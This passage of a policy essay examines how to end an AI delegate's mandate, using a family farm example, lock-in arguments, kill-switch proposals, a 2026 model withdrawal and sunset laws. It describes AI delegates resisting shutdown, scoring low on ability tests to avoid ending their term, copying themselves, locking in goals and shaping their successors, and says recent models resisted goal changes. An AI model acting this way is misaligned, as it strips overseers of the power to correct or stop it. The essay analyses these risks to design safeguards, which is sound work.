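The delegate's usefulness is probably the most serious threat to enforcement for a family like Anna's. If the farm earned £40,000 a year under David and earns £90,000 under the delegate, Ben loses £50,000 a year by enforcing the end date. The people with the best right to end the mandate would then lose the most from ending it. A government that relied on a delegate to run hospitals or collect taxes would have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

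Threatening an AI delegate with punishment might not work. Salib and Goldstein argue that sanctions barely deter an AI system that already expects people to switch it off. An enforcer would instead have to put pressure on the people and companies that keep the delegate running.

### The lock-in argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue at length in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals stable for so long that enforcers would never get another chance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. They call a feature of the world locked in once a wide range of possible long-run outcomes has become much narrower.

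The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI enough power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
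3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

The last step deals with the drift that Turgot saw in old foundations. MacAskill compares this step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. He thinks a country could do this within its own borders, and that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AGI enforced on both sides.

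A ruler could start with temporary control and keep extending it. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and describes a government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. If the terms keep doubling, five last 310 years in total and ten last more than 10,000. A fixed term, such as a ten-year mandate, therefore limits an AI delegate only if the delegate cannot use that time to weaken whoever is supposed to end the mandate.

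The argument holds only if designers can give an AGI a complicated goal that it will keep. Salib and Goldstein say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, which is only partly reassuring because a system with the wrong goal might keep it just as firmly. The AGI or its owners must also control enough force, and no rival or unexpected event must upset the arrangement. MacAskill expects such upsets to become rarer as fewer inventions remain to be made.

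In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) disputes an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change. Software does not age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that a single AI will suddenly leap far ahead of everyone else, which he thinks is the only way one power could take over the world.

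Firms and nations are weaker examples than they look, because they change as their people turn over, and AI could remove that turnover. Software is a better example, since each update gives someone a chance to change what a program does. Hanson's doubts about a takeover are reasonable too, but they matter less for Anna's family, because a delegate could outlast Clara without ruling the world. It would only have to be stronger than Clara and whoever was willing to help her.

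Hanson also argues that a central power strong enough to restrain all its competitors might fix its own values in place, so an enforcer that could defeat any AI delegate would need limits as well.

### What still favours the enforcer

AI systems depend on computers and electricity that other people own or supply. Even if Ben loses every argument with the delegate, he may be able to stop it by persuading its cloud provider to close the account.

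This works best when the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on the developer's own machines. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A delegate with money could also pay a different cloud company to run it. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre, and warn that models may soon be able to do so.

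Their proposal resembles an expiring charter. A register would list every AI agent and name the person legally responsible for it, and the agent's authority could be revoked. If banks and suppliers dealt only with registered agents, Anna's delegate would find it hard to buy feed on 2 January 2050. The scheme would work only if those businesses checked the register and nobody who profits from the delegates controlled it.

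Two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a more direct power in July 2026, when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Homeland security officials could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

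The bill would probably not help Ben, because a delegate that quietly runs a dairy after its term ends does not endanger lives or the economy. Even for dangerous systems, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

Other AI systems could help the enforcer too. Ben could use one to read every contract the delegate signs and another to answer its legal arguments, which would remove much of the delegate's advantage in speed and cost. But these systems have to be independent of Anna's delegate. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same problems, and a company that sells both may not want either to expose the other.

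### Can an AI be designed to accept its end?

Enforcement would be much easier if the delegate did not resist. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. But almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the delegate scores 10 points for each year it runs the farm well and nothing for a year when it is off. It would prefer to stay on because shutdown would lower its score, even if it had no fear of death.

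One possible remedy is to award the delegate points for shutting down, but the number is hard to choose. If shutdown earns 12 points, the delegate does better by getting itself switched off, perhaps by alarming Ben. If shutdown earns 8, it does better by keeping Ben away from the switch. If shutdown earns exactly 10, the delegate has no reason to cause or prevent it, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch or tell Ben about it.

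Another approach makes the system uncertain about its goal, so that it treats a person's objection as useful information. Suppose the delegate is considering draining a wet field. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would benefit the family by 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm them by 10. Going ahead regardless would bring an average benefit of 2 points. Letting Ben decide would raise the average to 6 if he vetoed the plan only when it was bad.

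The advantage can disappear as the delegate becomes more confident. If the delegate is 99 per cent sure the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 points. If Ben vetoes one good plan in ten by mistake, letting him decide is worth only about 8.9, so the delegate does better by ignoring him.

This approach is especially awkward when the principal is dead. Ben's objection may be poor evidence of what Anna wanted, particularly if she wrote the mandate to overrule him. To make the delegate corrigible, its designers would have to put living people's instructions above hers, so a settlor who wanted lasting control would look for a different product.

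A designer could instead write a rule that the delegate must obey any order to stop. The rule would have to specify who may give the order, and whether the delegate may argue against it, hide information that would lead someone to give it, or hand its work to another system before stopping. Perfect obedience would also be dangerous, because the delegate would obey a thief or a dictator as readily as Clara. Recent models have sometimes resisted attempts to change their goals or gone beyond what their developers intended, so designers cannot yet assume that a delegate will be corrigible.

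### The order of June 2026

The US government showed in 2026 how quickly a state can get a present-day AI system withdrawn. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

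The government was responding to a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic complied with the directive, but replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

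The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

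The government met most of the five conditions. Amazon researchers had reportedly noticed the problem, and officials had a security reason to act and an existing quarrel with Anthropic. Their standing was less certain. Rozenshtein thinks they probably relied on export control law, which nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. But they had plenty of force, because Anthropic is an American company and kept the model's weights on its own servers.

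Independence was more complicated. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments also lost access to a model important to their security. But both models were new, so few users can have depended on them completely. Withdrawing a system that had run a country's hospitals for twenty years would be much harder.

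The order also had effects beyond Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a supposedly voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. The scheme's rules were still secret in October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

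The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a model by giving orders to the company that runs it. The letter went to Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff withdrew the models. There was no contest between the government and an AI system, so the episode does not show what would happen if a stronger system had its own money, copies on other people's computers and a reason to stay on. It also does not show what would have happened if the company had refused.

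It also showed how few limits apply to the enforcer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that the government be required to send Congress written findings within 48 hours of such an order, and that the order lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Someone would have to enforce these limits too. The affected company would notice a breach and would gain by suing, but it might hesitate to sue officials whose approval it needed for its next model.

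## What should count as the end of an AI delegate's term?

People can enforce the end of an AI delegate's mandate only if they can tell when it has ended. Anna chose a date, 1 January 2050. She could instead have let the mandate run for Ben's lifetime, until the delegate had spent £2 million, or until the family voted to stop it. The choice among these endpoints can change how much the delegate gets to do by a factor of more than a thousand.

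The test for ending a delegate's term should be hard to manipulate, match the reason for the limit, and be met before the delegate does irreversible harm. If the limit exists because Anna could not foresee the future, the term should end when her knowledge is out of date. If it exists to stop a delegate from gathering too much wealth or power, the term should depend on how much the delegate has done.

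### Twenty years at fifty times human speed

A fixed date is the hardest endpoint to manipulate, because a delegate cannot delay it and anyone can check whether it has passed. Its weakness is that the number of years is usually arbitrary, as Dukeminier and Krier complained about the 90-year limit.

Setting a term in years also assumes that whoever serves it works at about human speed. If an AI delegate does in one year what would take a person 50, it does 1,000 person-years of work in a 20-year term. A thousand copies working equally fast would do a million person-years.

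Fifty is a plausible figure for some office work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon writes about 110 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A token is about three-quarters of a word, so that is about 60 times as fast as a person typing 80 words a minute. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, since much of what it writes is reasoning that nobody reads. Some work also depends on processes that can't be sped up, such as a cow's nine-month pregnancy.

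Cost limits the number of copies. Neon's test tasks took about 21 minutes and cost $6.44 each on average, so one copy working continuously would cost about $160,000 a year. A thousand copies would cost about $160 million a year, which is too much for a dairy farm but affordable for a government or a very large foundation.

The table applies the 50-fold speed to five clocks. It assumes that Ben dies in 2080, that the developer releases a new model every two weeks, and that the family ends the mandate the first time it votes.

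| When the term ends | How long it lasts | Work by one delegate (person-years) | Work by 1,000 copies (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 20 years | 1,000 | 1 million |
| When Ben dies | 54 years | 2,700 | 2.7 million |
| At the first two-yearly vote | 2 years | 100 | 100,000 |
| When the developer releases another model | 2 weeks | About 2 | About 1,900 |
| After 20 person-years of work | About 5 months for one delegate, 3½ hours for 1,000 copies | 20 | 20 |

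A human steward would do 20 person-years of work in a 20-year term. Only a limit on work allows an AI delegate the same amount regardless of its speed and number of copies. Anyone who sets the term in years therefore needs to limit copies too, or make the term much shorter. Working at human speed, 1,000 copies would do 20 person-years of work in about a week.

### Lives as a clock, if lives get longer

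A mandate that ends when Ben dies fits the old reason for measuring control by lives, since Anna knew Ben. But someone still has to decide whose lives count. In 1979 the American Law Institute endorsed a fixed list of measuring lives for "wait and see". Dukeminier and Krier call the list unworkable and full of gaps, and only Iowa adopted a version of it.

Settlors used to lengthen this period by naming healthy babies, and a delegate could manipulate it in other ways. If its mandate ends when Ben dies, it has a reason to keep him alive, which his family may welcome until his doctors advise stopping treatment. It also has a reason to hide his death. Hu and Long point out that living people can prove they are alive with a single signature, but proof of death always depends on someone else's testimony. It would therefore be safer to require Ben to confirm the mandate every few months and end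 it if he stops, although someone could still forge his signature or force him to sign.

Longer lifespans would further weaken a time limit measured by human lives. If medicine stopped ageing, and people died only from accidents and other causes that killed one person in 1,000 each year, the average life would last about 1,000 years. If a settlor named a dozen newborns, the last survivor would live about 3,100 years on average.

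Whether the term should grow with lifespans depends on the reason for the limit. Jefferson's concern was consent, which could justify a longer term, because people who agreed to an arrangement can still support or regret it if they are alive 400 years later. But Anna's knowledge of Ben at 30 would be a poor guide to what he needs at 400. A mandate that runs "until Ben dies or for 50 years, whichever comes first" would tie the delegate's term to the life of someone Anna knew without letting medicine extend her control beyond 50 years.

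### Model versions

Developers now release models too often for Anna's mandate to end whenever the model changes, though that rule has some logic because a new model may interpret the mandate differently from the old one. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis scored it just one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on its index of ability. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon also replaced Argon, another recent model, in Google's Gemini app.

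If every release ended the mandate, Ben would have to renew it about 26 times a year and would soon approve it without reading anything. The developer would also control when the mandate ended, since it can change a model without renaming it or give a new name to a small update. And an owner who has downloaded a model can keep running the same version forever, in which case the mandate would never end. A change of version is a better reason to retest the delegate than to end its mandate.

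### Work done and money spent

A limit on work or spending addresses the worry about accumulated power, and it accounts for how fast a delegate runs and how many copies of it exist. Such a limit has a medieval precedent. A general licence let Thorney Abbey acquire land worth £20 a year, and the abbey took 78 years to use up that allowance.

A limit on spending is easier to apply than a limit on work, because a bank can refuse payments once the budget is gone. Person-years can only be estimated, and a limit on tokens would become looser as models became able to do more with each token. A delegate could also get around a limit on its own work by hiring others. The hypothetical agents in Hu and Long's paper commission work from other agents, so a useful limit would have to include work the delegate pays others to do.

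The main problem with a budget is that important decisions can cost very little. Selling the farm would take one contract and a solicitor's fee, and would bring money in. A frugal delegate could also make £2 million last a century by spending £20,000 a year. The delegate therefore also needs an end date, and separate permission for any step the family could not reverse.

### Triggering events

Anna could also have set the mandate to end when a specific event happened, such as a jump in the delegate's ability. This condition is the one most closely tied to the reason for worrying about powerful AI, and it could end a mandate years before a fixed date would. But someone has to measure the jump, and a delegate that knows a high test score would end its mandate has a reason to score low.

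If the mandate ends only when a new version scores five points above the one before, the delegate could gain 20 points in 20 one-point upgrades without ending the mandate. Measuring from the version Anna approved would prevent that. A test of ability could still miss changes in speed. Neon scored only one point above Carbon, but it writes almost twice as fast, so in the 20-year example it could do nearly twice as much.

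Some events also happen too late to prevent the harm. If the trigger is a serious security breach, the mandate ends only after the breach has occurred. Events therefore work better as a way to end a mandate early than as the only way to end it.

### Fifty years of sunset laws

A sunset law ends a programme on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982 (McMurtry, *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 2002). Texas's sunset law gives each agency a closing date, which legislators can vote to extend, usually by 12 years (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, *What does “Sunset” mean?*).

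Legislators usually renew the agencies and laws they review under sunset rules. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) counted 505 recent reviews in 11 states, of which 104, or 21 per cent, ended in termination. Ohio accounted for 79 of the terminations, because it reviews large numbers of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the rate was about 11 per cent. None of the 48 reviews in Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware and Arizona ended in termination.

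The Texas commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes (7 per cent) outright. It closed another 54 but merged them with other bodies or moved their work elsewhere.

A programme that is reviewed every 12 years, with an 11 per cent chance of ending at each review, has about an even chance of surviving six reviews, or 72 years. A sunset clause with that termination rate would let many AI delegates outlast the people who appointed them.

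Sunset laws do sometimes end important regulation. Florida's ended state regulation of trucking in 1980, despite determined lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association, according to a report in the files of the Alaska Legislature. But the Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* suggests that the gains came mainly from the first reviews, which abolished agencies of little value, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive. Several states have repealed their sunset laws.

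Renewal can still improve a programme that nobody wants to close. The Texas commission, judging its own work, says that legislators have turned 80 per cent of its recommendations into law since 2001 and that it saves $17 for every dollar it receives. Baugus and Bose cite a comparison by Jonathan Waller which found that states with sunset laws spend only slightly less than other states, a difference that could be due to chance. Each review also takes hundreds or thousands of hours of staff time.

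An AI delegate could probably learn faster than a state agency how to survive reviews. If it also writes the accounts that Ben and Clara read before voting, they may renew it based on its own description of its work. An auditor independent of the delegate would help, as would a worked-out alternative for the family to vote for.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is an example of a powerful programme that reached its end date. It allowed American agencies to collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a separate court order for each target. In 2008, Congress gave it an end date, then set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

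Congress has changed the law mainly during those renewals, both narrowing and expanding the government's powers. In 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the rules for FBI searches. The same act widened the range of companies that have to help and added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Members of Congress disagreed about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. Congress extended the deadline by ten days, then passed a second extension, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

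The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. In March the court that supervises it had approved another year of collection, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps such orders in force until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

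On 18 November Congress had still not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The deadline did give critics more power. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. But the law's supporters were trying to hold the vote before a new and probably more sceptical Congress took office. Whoever sets the date of a renewal vote can affect who gets to vote, and a family could likewise exclude Clara by voting just before she turned 18.

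### What a fixed end costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of a good manager. Suppose Ben dies in 2038, when Clara is two, and the delegate runs the farm well for her. On 1 January 2050, when Clara is 13, she loses that manager eight years before she can take the land. The old perpetuity period allowed 21 years after a death partly for this reason. A living guardian with power to grant one short extension could protect her, as long as the delegate did not choose the guardian.

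Handovers can also be disorderly. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). When Section 702 lapsed, it was unclear whether agencies could add new targets and whether companies would keep cooperating, as Defense One (2026) reported. If a company refused, a court could typically take up to 30 days to decide whether to compel it.

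A term can also end gradually. If Colorado's legislature does not renew a regulator, the regulator gets a year to wind up its work, according to *Colorado Law Summary*. Agencies that use Section 702 will still have a weaker power after March 2027, because they will be able to ask a court for permission to watch individual targets. Similarly, Anna's delegate could lose the power to borrow, sell land or sign new contracts in January 2050 but go on ordering feed for three months, because the cows will still need to eat. The list of remaining powers would have to be short, or the winding-up period would become another term.

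A known end date also gives a delegate a reason to make long commitments before then. It could sign a 20-year supply contract in its last week and influence the farm until 2069. A ban on long contracts in the final year would only lead it to sign them before that year starts. A better rule would require a living person to approve any contract that outlasts the mandate, whenever the delegate signs it.

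There is some evidence that language models change their behaviour near a known end. Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, had a leading model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The model stopped cooperating near the end, with an effect of 0.89, against 0.16 for a simpler learning program. The effect disappeared when Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels. Apparently the model had recognised a famous game and played it the way textbooks describe. The test was small and run only three times, so it is weak evidence of how a delegate would manage a farm, but it is a reason to limit last-minute commitments in advance.

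### Authority, copies and assets

A delegate's work can continue after its authority ends. Section 702 lapsed in June, and the surveillance continued. In 2025 Texas closed its Lottery Commission and moved the lottery to another department, so people could still buy tickets. Anna's family therefore needs to know which parts of the delegate have to stop.

Hu and Long divide their imagined agent into parts that can change separately. A signed will contains the dead person's instructions and cannot be changed. A memory records what the agent has done, and a model, which can be upgraded, interprets the will and the memory. The agent also has money and other agents working for it.

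This division suggests that the family need not destroy the model. Anna's delegate probably runs on a model that millions of other customers use, so Ben could not delete it and would gain nothing by doing so. Her instructions, the delegate's memory of the farm, and its access to the bank account together make it Anna's. Ben should cancel the access first, because the rest can do much less without money or legal authority. He should also end the mandates of any agents the delegate has hired.

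Copies are harder to deal with. Under Liu's resettability test, a system's end is not final if someone outside it can restore it after its "death" or save it by copying it elsewhere. Hu and Long designed their agent to be revivable, so it fails the test. It shuts down in stages when its money runs low, and anyone who holds its memory can later revive it for a reward. If Ben only switches the delegate off, an old backup could resume the mandate in 2060. To prevent this, he would have to find and delete copies of its instructions and access keys, and the bank would have to reject the old keys in case he missed one.

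The assets should pass to people. If the delegate has built up a reserve of £500,000, Clara should receive it along with the farm. If the money instead stays in an account set aside for "continuing the delegate's work", it can pay for a replacement with the same instructions.

### A successor that learned from its predecessor

Replacement is the hardest case, because a delegate could obey every rule about ending its term and still control what comes next. Suppose in 2049 it recommends a newer system to run the farm, writes the tests the candidates have to pass, and supplies the records used to train the winner. The new system may then make all the same decisions, even though the old delegate stopped on time.

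Human institutions choose their own successors too, and a founder's influence fades partly because each new trustee has different convictions. Liu argues that a new AI model lacks this fresh start because developers build it on what its predecessor accumulated. In three sets of historical family and teaching records, a parent's or teacher's status predicted the next generation's only imperfectly. Among European nobles, the correlation was about 0.39. If that figure held at each step, the correlation between a noble's status and a great-grandchild's would be only about 0.06. In a simulated machine population whose members copied their skills forward, the correlation between generations was about 1.0.

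The simulated result follows largely from the set-up, because Liu's program copies all of each dying agent's skills. A developer who trains a new model changes a lot, deliberately or by accident. But a settlor who wanted lasting control would try to make the real process as close to copying as possible.

A rule could close the simplest route by treating any system that starts with the old delegate's instructions or memory as the same delegate, subject to the same term. Ben and Clara would have to write a new mandate and choose the new system themselves, preferably with advice from someone who had no part in the old arrangement. The rule would not catch influence through training data, which may be impossible to trace. Forbidding all influence would also be unreasonable. Clara will have learned about farming from Ben, and nobody thinks that makes her ownership less real.

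A fresh start would lose what the delegate had learned about the drainage, the herd and the neighbours. Written records can preserve that knowledge without copying the system. In another of Liu's simulations, newcomers who had only a shared record to learn from scored about 0.93 on a task when earlier agents' skills died with them. When agents copied their skills to successors and left no record, newcomers scored 0.50, no better than chance. Liu built record-keeping into the first version, however, and when it was optional and carried a penalty, agents mostly did not evolve it.

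A mandate should therefore require the delegate, from its first year, to keep records that people can read. Those records could still favour the old way of running the farm, for example by leaving out every year in which wheat would have paid better than milk. Ben could ask a neighbouring farmer to check the records while the delegate is still working and can answer questions.
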